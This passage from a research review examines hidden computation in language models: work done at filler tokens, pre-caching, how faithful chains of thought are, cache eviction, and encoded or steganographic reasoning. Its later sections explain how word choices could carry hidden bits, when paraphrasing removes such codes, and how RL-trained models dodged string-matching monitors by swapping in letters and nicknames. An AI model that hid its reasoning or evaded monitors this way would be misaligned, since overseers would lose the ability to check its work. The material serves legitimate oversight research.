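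These explanations are conjectures, and the transplants don't show how much of the normal calculation happens at the dots. Ranks don't show this either, because a token ranked fifteenth can still have a very small probability. Transplanting states at the question instead of the dots would help show whether the dots hold enough information to produce the answer.

### Finding the values without knowing them

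The researchers knew which numbers to look for in the states, but an auditor usually won't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that starts from the hidden states alone and needs no training. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers. It subtracts each token's average probability across all questions from that token's probability, which removes punctuation and other tokens that always score highly. It adds up the results over these layers and positions and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals.

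Another language model, the judge, receives this list without the question or the answer and has to name the hidden values. One such list starts with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". The number 5 and the symbol "Np" come a little later. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. The eighth entry is "Californ", and californium is element 98, the sum of 5 and 93.

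The researchers counted a success if the hidden value was among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two. The rates below are for questions the models answered correctly.

| Task and model | No judge (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 85 | 89 | 94 |
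| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 51 | 82 |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74 | 76 | 90 |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 67 | 86 | 93 |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62 | 84 | 90 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

With the better judge, recovery is between 82 and 94 per cent. The judge helps most on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, where it more than doubles the rate. Its success rate fell to almost zero when it received the list from a different question, so it isn't guessing from the type of task.

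Two further controls test the numbers in the list and the words around them separately. Removing everything except the numbers lowered Sonnet's rate for DeepSeek V3 from 82 to 36 per cent, about the same as with no judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered it to 39 per cent. The researchers conclude that the judge uses the words to choose among numbers already in the list. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judge still named both numbers that often after they had been removed. Presumably it recognised the elements and knew their atomic numbers.

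This matters because the names of the elements are in the question. Finding "boron" at the dots shows that information from the question has reached them, but not that the model has retrieved the number 5. The rates without a judge are therefore the safer measure of hidden computation in two-fact addition. The equations give the judge no words to use, so it adds nothing to the rates there. In the equations, the unwritten value is among the top two numbers 82 per cent of the time and among the top five 95 per cent of the time. The number it was computed from, which is printed in the prompt, is in the top five only 22 per cent of the time, so the states at the dots aren't just copies of the prompt.

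Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks like these, which they chose because each hidden result is a single number or name. The logit lens describes states only in vocabulary tokens, so a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find than an atomic number, although a capable judge might infer it from related words. The judge also had help in the addition tasks, because its instructions specified how many numbers to look for. The tasks gave the models no reason to hide their work, and a model trained to make its states look harmless might defeat the procedure. Outsiders can't use the procedure on models whose internal states they can't access.

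### One ordinary pass spread over many positions

The readings could come from a step-by-step derivation with the words left out, or from the calculation a model does in any single pass. To compare these possibilities, Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning, and averaged the readings over 500 questions in each condition.

Without filler, the whole chain of values is readable at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same order by layer but are spread across the dot positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. The states at the dots therefore look more like an ordinary forward pass spread over many positions than like an unwritten chain of thought.

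The comparison is visual and covers only one task. Averaging could also hide a step-by-step method if its steps fell at different dots in different questions. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the model uses different algorithms with dots and with written reasoning. But their interpretation is consistent with the limit on serial depth, since dots add positions but not layers.

This makes the equations puzzling, because accuracy nearly doubled even though the four operations depend on one another. The two explanations for multi-hop questions could also apply here. The dots may let the model do each operation in fewer layers, as the commenter on *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* suggested, or they may make each operation more reliable. Both explanations remain conjectures, and the readings fit either one.

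Older work on questions without filler suggests why the layer at which a step finishes could matter. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to identify John Lennon before it can name Yoko Ono. The researchers collected about 82,000 such sentences and tested six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They excluded cases in which a model reached the answer by a shortcut, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono.

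To read a state, the researchers copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first became readable at the word "Imagine", in layer 8 on average. Ono became readable at the last word of the sentence, around layer 17. When the researchers blocked attention between the two words, the answer often changed. The model had worked out an intermediate result at one position and used it at another without writing it, so this kind of bypass also occurs at the words of an ordinary question.

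Biran and colleagues then examined sentences that a model completed wrongly even though it knew both facts separately. They suggest that layers differ in which facts they can supply, so a model that identifies Lennon too late may have already passed the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. They tested this by copying a state from a higher layer back into a lower one at the same position and letting the model continue. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and the position.

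That range is an upper estimate of how often lateness causes the errors. The researchers counted an error as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 combinations, so some corrections may be luck. Their other evidence is also mixed, since Lennon's counterpart appeared later on average in wrong answers than in correct ones in only four of the six models. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou have since traced many failures on such questions to the stage where the model extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

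Writing "John Lennon" has a similar effect to copying a state back, because the name enters at the first layer. Dots can't do this, but they might still help the model finish the first lookup in a lower layer, so that the second starts early enough to use the layers it needs. In two-fact addition, by contrast, neither lookup depends on the other. Only the addition has to come after them, and it is also the step that was missing from the wrong answers.

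### When a hidden channel goes unused

A model may hardly need a hidden channel, even one its developers built for reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, that feed the last layer's vector back into the first layer in place of a sampled token. Both designs learn this from written chains of thought. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, to take six of these hidden steps before answering, then cut the steps short to see when the answer stopped changing.

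On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. A version of GPT-2 Small that reasoned in text needed 46 per cent of its written steps on one set and 92 per cent on the other. Coconut scored 98 per cent on the harder puzzles, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained to answer immediately. If Coconut gets the same answers without the hidden steps, its higher score probably came from the way it was trained rather than from hidden reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut may still carry out a search in those steps when it has them.

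On arithmetic word problems, the two models needed between half and two-thirds of their hidden steps. The researchers used the logit lens to look for a complete solution, with each result appearing after the numbers that produced it. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found one in 93 per cent of Coconut's correct answers and 71 per cent of CODI's, compared with 36 and 24 per cent of wrong answers. They rarely found solutions to other problems, so the method doesn't find a solution in just any list of numbers. It did worse on longer problems, with the rate for Coconut falling from 99 per cent with two steps to 38 per cent with five.

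The logic puzzles give reason for caution in interpreting the states decoded at the dots. Brauer and colleagues decoded states from questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, but the model could have answered many of these without filler. On one-fact addition, it was right 54 per cent of the time without dots and 72 per cent with them. For many questions, the numbers decoded at the dots may therefore duplicate work that the model would otherwise have done elsewhere. The transplants show that the dots influence the answer when present, and the gain in accuracy shows that some answers need them.

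Kimi K2.5's states at the dots were about as readable as Kimi K2's, with both addends among the top two numbers in 81 per cent of correct answers. Its training to reason in text had evidently not removed its ability to use filler. However, the researchers suppressed its written reasoning for the test, so the result does not show whether reasoning models do similar hidden work in the text they normally write.

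## Work done ahead of the text in ordinary reasoning

Filler is an extreme case because the model has no word to choose at a dot. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model has to choose each word, but its layers may still compute more than that choice requires and leave the extra results for later positions to use.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Suppose a model writes, "Let me add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon." The word after "tungsten" is "and", and tungsten's atomic number, 74, doesn't help to predict it. If the model retrieves 74 at "tungsten" anyway, for use at a later position, it is *pre-caching*. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) contrast this with a rival hypothesis, *breadcrumbs*, in which a model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of that also happens to be useful at later positions. For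 instance, recognising that a text is in French helps to predict the next word and every word after it.

The two hypotheses disagree about why a useful state is there, but either kind of state can pass work to later positions without that work appearing in the text. Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence on whether a bridge can carry a lorry, and has to choose between "Fortunately" and "Unfortunately". To choose well, it may have to work out the load. The chosen word shows the conclusion but not the figure for the load, which stays in the cached states as a breadcrumb that later positions can use.

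Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error, summed over all positions. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. The direction of adjustment is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$ itself, while those with $j > i$ change what the model computes there to help a later position. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j > i$ and called the result *myopic training*. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but training never shapes those states to suit later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

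Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin toss, which is heads with probability $p$. On tails it only has to repeat $x_n$. On heads it has to output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer transformer can do this by computing one sine at every position in its first layer and adding up the last ten in its second. Otherwise, it has to compute all ten sines in one layer. When $p$ is 0.01, there is a 90 per cent chance that no later position will use a given sine. The ordinary model still computed the sines, and simple probes could read them from the states after the first layer. Its error was 0.096 for this value of $p$ and below 0.02 for the larger ones, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The myopic models' errors were between 0.97 and 1.26,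 so they had learned very little.

The gap was small on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier positions at all. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier text. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to read, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

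Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size. The true gap could be larger, because these runs started from weights already trained in the ordinary way, and a short period of myopic training may not have removed all the pre-caching. The team concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. In a separate test on multiplication, they found signs that models need pre-caching to use filler tokens.

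None of these models was large by current standards, and 64 tokens is too short for a chain of thought. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a different method, compressing a model's internal states into a small set of codes and measuring how much information they contained about later tokens. On text generated from a grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, where it helps to know the end of the route before choosing the first step, the states also contained a good deal of information about distant tokens. How far ahead this information extends evidently depends on the task. The measure can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, though, because it counts information about later tokens regardless of why it is there.

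DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, provides some evidence of preparation because its states at filler positions contain atomic numbers, which don't help predict another dot. Training may further encourage reasoning models to prepare, because it rewards the final answer, which can come thousands of tokens after the computation it depends on. Wu and colleagues' experiments didn't include this kind of training.

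### When the intermediate results appear

A more direct approach is to record when each intermediate result first becomes readable. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) does this for short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, a model copies the equations and solves them in order, writing "B = 5", then "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The models solved nearly all the problems in this form.

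The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, position and layer to read the variable's value from the residual stream. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. The test problems used sums that hadn't appeared in training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. The researchers counted a value as present once a probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

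In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, neither value passed that threshold before the chain of thought began. Both passed it during the chain, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the number. In harder problems with three dependent additions, Qwen2.5-7B also reached each value in turn as it wrote. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers while they write, and that the written chain faithfully reflects this.

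Accuracies below the threshold also differed between the two steps. Before the chain began, probes for A, which takes two additions, were right 18 to 26 per cent of the time. For five of the nine models, the accuracy was exactly 17.8 per cent, which is probably the result of always guessing the most common value. Probes for B, which takes only one addition, were right 29 to 67 per cent of the time, with the highest accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B. The models had therefore often made some progress on the easy step while reading the question. Linear probes can also miss a value that the model represents in a more complicated way.

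To find out which states the answer depended on, the researchers kept the visible text fixed and replaced internal states with those from a different problem. Each replacement covered one equation and four layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the written chain often changed the answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the chain, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. In some other model families, the question's states did affect that number, but only weakly.

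The donor run had a different text, so this is not quite the fixed-text test needed to detect the bypass. If the other problem's chain read "B = 2 + 4", the copied states represented the written 4 along with anything else the model had computed there. The result shows that the latest relevant equation matters most, but not whether the model used only what was written in it. Replacing four layers at a time could also miss information stored in several places.

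### Written numbers that work like variables

Changing the text can show whether a model relies on a written result. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, to multiply long numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When answering directly, the model began to struggle at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on longer numbers. With a written chain of thought, it was almost always right.

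The words in the chain were unnecessary. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on chains that contained only numbers and symbols, it did as well as before or slightly better. They then replaced each intermediate number with a single special token whose vector encoded all the digits. Accuracy on multiplication barely changed except on one size of grid, where it fell by 9 per cent.

The researchers also changed one number in a chain and let the model continue. When they raised a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, it wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. The later steps used the new value, as a program would if someone changed one of its variables. When the model ignored a change, the step was usually an easy one. For example, when they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, it still answered 7967, because it could copy the number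 without using the carry in the text.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much work the model could do between recorded values. In the grid problem, they merged neighbouring values so that the model had to do up to three operations per token instead of one. It still handled values of one or two digits, but accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. Probes could decode the next value only from about layer 20 upwards, which is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' finding that a model computes a number shortly before writing it.

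These results are strong evidence that text can carry a computation, at least in a small model fine-tuned to write every intermediate value. We can infer less from them about what a model does when it chooses its own steps, because fine-tuning taught this one exactly which numbers to write and use.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

In longer and freer chains of thought, many written steps seem to make almost no difference to the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on standard mathematics problems. They took one step at a time, cut off the chain after it, and added "The final result is" to make the model answer. They then slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed.

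A step can seem unimportant because earlier steps already provide the same information. Zhao and colleagues therefore made the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. If $C$ is the earlier text, $s$ the step, $y$ the original answer, and a prime marks a version with changed numbers, the *true-thinking score* is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

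They call a step *decorative* if its score is at most 0.005, meaning the changes moved the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model on competition problems, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. Decorative steps were mixed in with the others throughout the chains, and in some of them the model appeared to check its own work.

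The low scores could mean that the model had already found the answer internally, but they could also result partly from how the steps were scored. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so a step that sets up later work may score low even if the solution depends on it. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unlikely to give its eventual answer whether or not one number is right. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

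Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by removing steps and giving the shortened chain back to the model. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, they could remove up to half the steps, lowest-scoring first, and keep most of the accuracy. When they removed the highest-scoring steps first, accuracy fell quickly. The low-scoring steps were evidently dispensable once the chain existed, but they may still have mattered while the model was writing it, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the removed ones in its context.

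Another experiment avoids part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own chains with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent while its average chain shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper gives the reduction as 66 per cent, which is the share that remained.) The model could write shorter chains from the start and still get the answers, which means that much of its earlier text was unnecessary. It may have learned to do the missing steps internally, or those steps may never have contributed anything.

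The three sets of findings are compatible. Kudo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used problems in which each written number was an input to the next, and the models had learned the format from examples or fine-tuning. The chains that Zhao and colleagues studied contain repetition, checking and false starts, and many of the problems may be easy for the largest models. A model can depend completely on some written numbers and ignore others in the same chain. Even in the arithmetic problems, it does the addition internally and writes only the result. The amount of work it does internally varies before it reaches the next result it needs to write.

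### What survives when software deletes the cache

Engineers have run many relevant tests for practical reasons. To save memory, some software permanently deletes cache entries during generation, which is called *eviction*. The words remain in the transcript, but the model can no longer read the deleted states. Most methods try to predict which entries the model will need. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose entries at random.

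Their method keeps every entry for the prompt and deletes entries from the reasoning at random, separately for each attention head. They tested it on four models at about a quarter of the usual cache size. It did about as well as the best existing method, which suggests that the choice of entries within the reasoning hardly matters. Protecting the prompt, by contrast, made an enormous difference:

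| Cached states kept | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 (%) | Qwen3-4B, GPQA (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, MATH500 (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.9 | 56.2 | 92.2 | 70.7 |
| Random selection from everything | 45.9 | 23.1 | 75.9 | 43.4 |
| Whole prompt, random selection from the reasoning | 87.4 | 53.0 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| Only the most recent text | 24.6 | 9.3 | 66.5 | 32.3 |
| Whole prompt and the most recent text | 84.3 | 51.9 | 88.4 | 65.8 |

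The models kept most of their accuracy on MATH500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions) after losing about three quarters of the states from their reasoning, provided they could still read the question.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. As a model reasons, it restates the values it is still using, so deleting one copy does little harm. Each attention head also stores its own keys and values for every token. To test whether the heads back one another up, the researchers inserted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into real chains of thought and asked for the value about 1,500 tokens later. Qwen3-4B has eight sets of keys and values per layer. It recalled the value 3 per cent of the time when only the best set kept the fact, 60 per cent with two sets, 83 per cent with three, and 99 per cent with all eight.

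Redundancy does not protect information that appears only once in a chain. When a passcode appeared once and the model needed it after 57 rounds of deletion, random selection never preserved it. A method that favours cache entries unlike the rest preserved it 84 per cent of the time, but was no better than random selection on most of the real problems. This suggests that reasoning models rarely need something they wrote only once, long before.

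The model computed the surviving states while the deleted ones were still there, so this result does not show that the text carries the reasoning and the cached states are expendable. Suppose the model derives $x = 7$ over several hundred tokens and software then deletes the derivation. The state at "7" may contain more than the number, such as which case it applies to or how reliable the derivation was, and later positions can still read all of that. Unwritten results could survive deletion for the same reason as written ones if the model stores them at many positions.

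The model can also repair some of the damage, since deletion happens while it is still writing. It can derive a lost value again from the question, which may be one reason the prompt matters so much. In Kudo and colleagues' short problems, the question's states mattered little once the model had copied out the equations. But a long chain of thought may never restate the whole question, and the model may need to return to it many times.

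### Keeping the words and changing the states

A researcher can test what information the remaining states hold from the deleted text by recomputing them without it. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMENTO* with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to reason in blocks. At the end of each block, the model writes a short summary, and the software deletes the block from the cache. The model can then read only the question, the summaries and the current block. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194.

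Normally each summary keeps the states that the model computed while it could still read the block. In the comparison, the software recomputed those states from the question and the summaries alone, without changing the summaries' words. Accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent.

The normal figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the other from eight. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most about 3.4 points, so sampling luck can't explain the 15-point drop. However, the set of problems is small, and the result covers only one model.

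Kontonis and colleagues also looked for information that was in the summaries' states but not in their words. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small network to read it from the keys and values at the summary that followed. The network got 60 to 70 per cent of the digits right, although the summary's words were unrelated to the passcode. At the next summary, which the model wrote after losing access to the block, the network still got 26.7 per cent right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and the network scored the same at a summary written before the passcode appeared.

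At 26.7 per cent accuracy per digit, the complete passcode is almost never recovered, but some information passed from one summary to the next without appearing in either. The researchers found a similar leak in a small transformer trained on artificial data. It stayed constant as the transformer got better at its task, so they attribute it to the architecture rather than to anything the model learned. The leak occurs because states retain some of what the model has read. It is neither pre-caching nor a breadcrumb, since the passcode had no use in the problem.

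The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the model used information from the original states, but it probably overstates how much the model needed them. Kontonis and colleagues had trained the model with those states in place, so recomputing them created conditions that were absent from training. A model trained with recomputed states might learn to write fuller summaries and lose much less accuracy.

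Information that bypasses a summary may still appear in the full transcript. If the model wrote a useful equation in a block but left it out of the summary, the original states might still carry the equation forward, but the recomputed states would not. Losing the equation would count towards the 15 points even though anyone could read it in the transcript and no unwritten reasoning had taken place. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost information never appeared in the text.

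Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's internal states while keeping the words fixed. They calculated the average difference between the states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In their tests, adding this difference to the states at a step the model had been ignoring could make it follow an error in that step. Subtracting the difference could make the model ignore an error it had followed. The same words can therefore affect the model more or less depending on the internal states there. But the researchers supplied the change, so the experiment doesn't show what the states would normally contribute.

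To measure unwritten work in an ordinary chain of thought, a test would have to keep the entire chain readable and change only what its states hold beyond the words. Transplanting states between questions works at filler positions because a row of dots fits any question, but thousands of words of real reasoning seldom fit two questions. Software could instead recompute the states of a finished chain with the question hidden, then let the model see the question again and continue. If accuracy fell, the original states probably contained something from the question that the chain didn't express. The comparison would need models trained under both conditions. Otherwise, accuracy could fall just because the model had never read states of that kind, as may be the case with the summaries.

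## Encoded reasoning and steganography

A model can also write down an intermediate result in a form that people can't understand, as the program that added ten to every Catalan number did. Text is *encoded reasoning* if a model uses it for its working but an ordinary reader can't recover that working from it. If the text also reads as ordinary writing, the reasoning is *steganographic*, meaning that it hides the fact that there is a message at all.

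Filler and encoded text both hide the model's working from the reader, but they carry intermediate results differently. A row of dots is the same for every question, so any intermediate result has to pass through the cache. Encoded text changes with the result, so the result passes through the token bottleneck, as it would in plain reasoning. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call reasoning text *load-bearing* if the model uses information in its particular tokens, as with encoded text. They call reasoning *internalised* if the model computes at the extra positions but the choice of tokens there doesn't matter, as with filler.

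### Why a code adds depth

The four-layer toy transformer could never do more than four table lookups by writing dots. Suppose it instead writes its latest result as a nonsense word, with a different word for each of the hundred numbers. The word enters the first layer at the next position, so the model can do four more lookups there, just as if it had written the number. This works even if nobody else can read the words, as long as the model has learned which number each one stands for.

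Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe the risk in terms of serial steps. A model without steganography has to make its reasoning explicit after about as many steps as it has layers, but a model with steganography could in principle hide that many steps for each token it writes. For 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,000 steps instead of 60. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every token carries forward everything the next step needs and that encoding and decoding the hidden reasoning uses no layers.

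### From open ciphers to innocent text

Codes differ in how easily a reader can tell that they are missing something. If a model replaces every letter with another, the result is hard to read, but anyone can see that it needs deciphering. Private shorthand, which may consist of abbreviations, symbols or familiar words with new meanings, is less obvious. A reader may work some of it out from the context or may misread it without noticing. Innocent-looking text gives the reader no reason to look for a second meaning. Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022) distinguishes steganography from code words and encryption by whether the text arouses suspicion, because the mere presence of code words or encryption can reveal that something is hidden.

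| Text between question and answer | What carries the intermediate result | What an ordinary reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | the cached states | text with no content |
| Plain reasoning | the text | the working |
| Open cipher | the text | something that clearly needs deciphering |
| Private shorthand | the text | odd writing, partly guessable |
| Innocent-looking code | the text | ordinary writing |

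Researchers don't agree on what counts as steganography. Skaf and colleagues include any reasoning that a model depends on and a particular monitor fails to detect, even if the monitor only searches for forbidden words. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reserves the term for text that appears to be reasoning about one topic while the model uses it to reason about another. *NEST* (2026), a study of the same ability, also objects to counting ciphers as steganography. By the narrower definition, much of what researchers reported as steganographic reasoning in 2025 was encoded reasoning.

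### How much a choice of words can carry

An innocent-looking code has to use choices that would be open to any writer. If $k$ wordings are equally likely at some point in a text, choosing one of them carries $\log_2 k$ bits. A choice among four carries two bits, so ten such choices carry

$$10 \times \log_2 4 = 20 \text{ bits},$$

enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities.

But wordings are rarely equally likely. If a writer normally uses one of the four 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, a code that keeps to those proportions carries only about 1.36 bits per choice. Using all four equally often would raise that to the full two bits, but someone who counted the wordings could notice the change.

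Roger and Greenblatt estimated the total amount of choice, in bits, in answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model. Answers to open-ended requests averaged 783 bits and 1,274 characters, while answers to algebra problems averaged 521 bits and 807 characters. A disguised code could use only some of these bits, because many of the choices affect what the answer means.

Twenty bits is far less than the cache holds, but it can be enough for a problem with many dependent steps. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so recording their order after a shuffle takes about 6.9 bits. Four choices, each among four wordings, provide 8 bits. A text with 200 such choices could therefore record 50 successive orders. After recording each one, the model could start again from the first layer with the updated order.

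### What rewording does to a code

Paraphrasing should destroy a code hidden in the choice of words. If a paraphraser picks each of the ten wordings at random, the chance that all ten match the original is about one in a million. Plain reasoning should survive, because "74 plus 6" means the same thing in any wording, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing suggests a code.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording chains of thought from the same assistant as in their filler experiment. They reworded only the first part of each chain, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. A language model did the rewording without seeing the question, to keep it from steering the reasoning towards the right answer. The assistant then continued from the reworded text and answered. Accuracy stayed close to the original on nearly all the question sets.

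This is good evidence against a code on the algebra problems. Written reasoning hardly helped on the other sets, so there was little benefit for a code to explain. The chains were also short, averaging four sentences. Developers have since trained models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and this result can't rule out a code in those longer chains.

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information rewording removes. They wrote programs that hid random messages in a model's answers by six methods, had GPT-3.5 reword the answers, and tried to recover the messages. For most of the methods they used GPT-4, a stronger model than the paraphraser, to write the answers. If a message has $n$ bits and a share $f$ of messages comes through intact, they estimate the capacity as

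$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1), \qquad H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f).$$

Here $H(f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given message came through.

A 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in twenty gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits. The formula treats every damaged message as a total loss, so it underestimates how much information gets through.

After rewording, almost every method carried less than two bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt put the overall capacity at no more than three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, encoding one ordering of five objects would take more than two kilobytes, or around 400 words, which would make long hidden calculations impractical. Rewording hardly affected the quality of the algebra answers but made the open-ended answers measurably worse.

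Rewording is a limited safeguard. To trust the paraphraser, a developer would want it to be too weak to read or preserve the code, but a weak model may be unable to replace choices that take skill. It may not know a good alternative to an unusual example, or whether two lines of a program can be swapped. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports an encoding that survived rewording on four open-weight models, so a model's accuracy holding up after its reasoning is reworded no longer rules out a code.

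### Training models to use a code

Ordinary text contains almost no encoded reasoning, so a model has little chance to learn it in pre-training. Roger and Greenblatt explain how later training could produce it anyway. Developers reward correct answers, but may also penalise some intermediate steps because they take up space or displease users. If the model happens to keep those steps in a form that avoids the penalty, training will reinforce this.

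They demonstrated the ability by teaching it directly, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 examples to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user's biography gave a birth year, an age at the time of a US presidential election, and whether the user liked the winner. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out which election it was. One version answered immediately and matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Another learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each standing for a different election year, and matched the user's views 80 per cent of the time.

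In a control version with a random introduction, the model did no better than when it answered at once. The gain therefore came from the information in the introduction rather than from the extra positions. The demonstration is small, since the code carried just one value of about four bits. In two of the six training runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately.

Skaf and colleagues let a model develop its own code through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The reward went up for a correct answer and down for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. They also penalised very short responses, because the model could otherwise have avoided the penalty for forbidden strings by writing no reasoning.

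In one task, a 3-billion-parameter model did multiplication. When the researchers banned the usual multiplication symbol, the model used a word instead. They extended the list of banned strings twice, finally to about 70, and each time the model switched to a substitute that wasn't on the list. The penalty changed the notation but not the method, and a person could still easily follow the working.

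In a second task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips. The researchers banned the words for the two sides and their abbreviations, and the model replaced them with two arbitrary letters. To test whether it relied on these letters, the researchers filled in the first one, using the same letter for all 320 problems. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55 per cent. A model that always continued from the given letter would score close to 50 per cent if that letter were right for about half the problems. When the researchers filled in the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent.

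The third task involved stories about what various characters know and believe. The researchers penalised a 7-billion-parameter model for using some characters' names, and it began to replace them, for instance with nicknames. It soon did the same with names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned a general habit rather than a fixed list of substitutes. It still used real names some of the time.

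In these cases, the monitor missed text that the model's reasoning depended on, but the monitor could only match strings, and the researchers could identify the substitutes by reading. The codes were also hard to produce, and only one of the three final runs on the coin task found one within six hours. According to *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an account of the work behind these results, most attempts failed because the model never came across a code during training or found another way to cheat the monitor.

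### Hiding a message and computing with it

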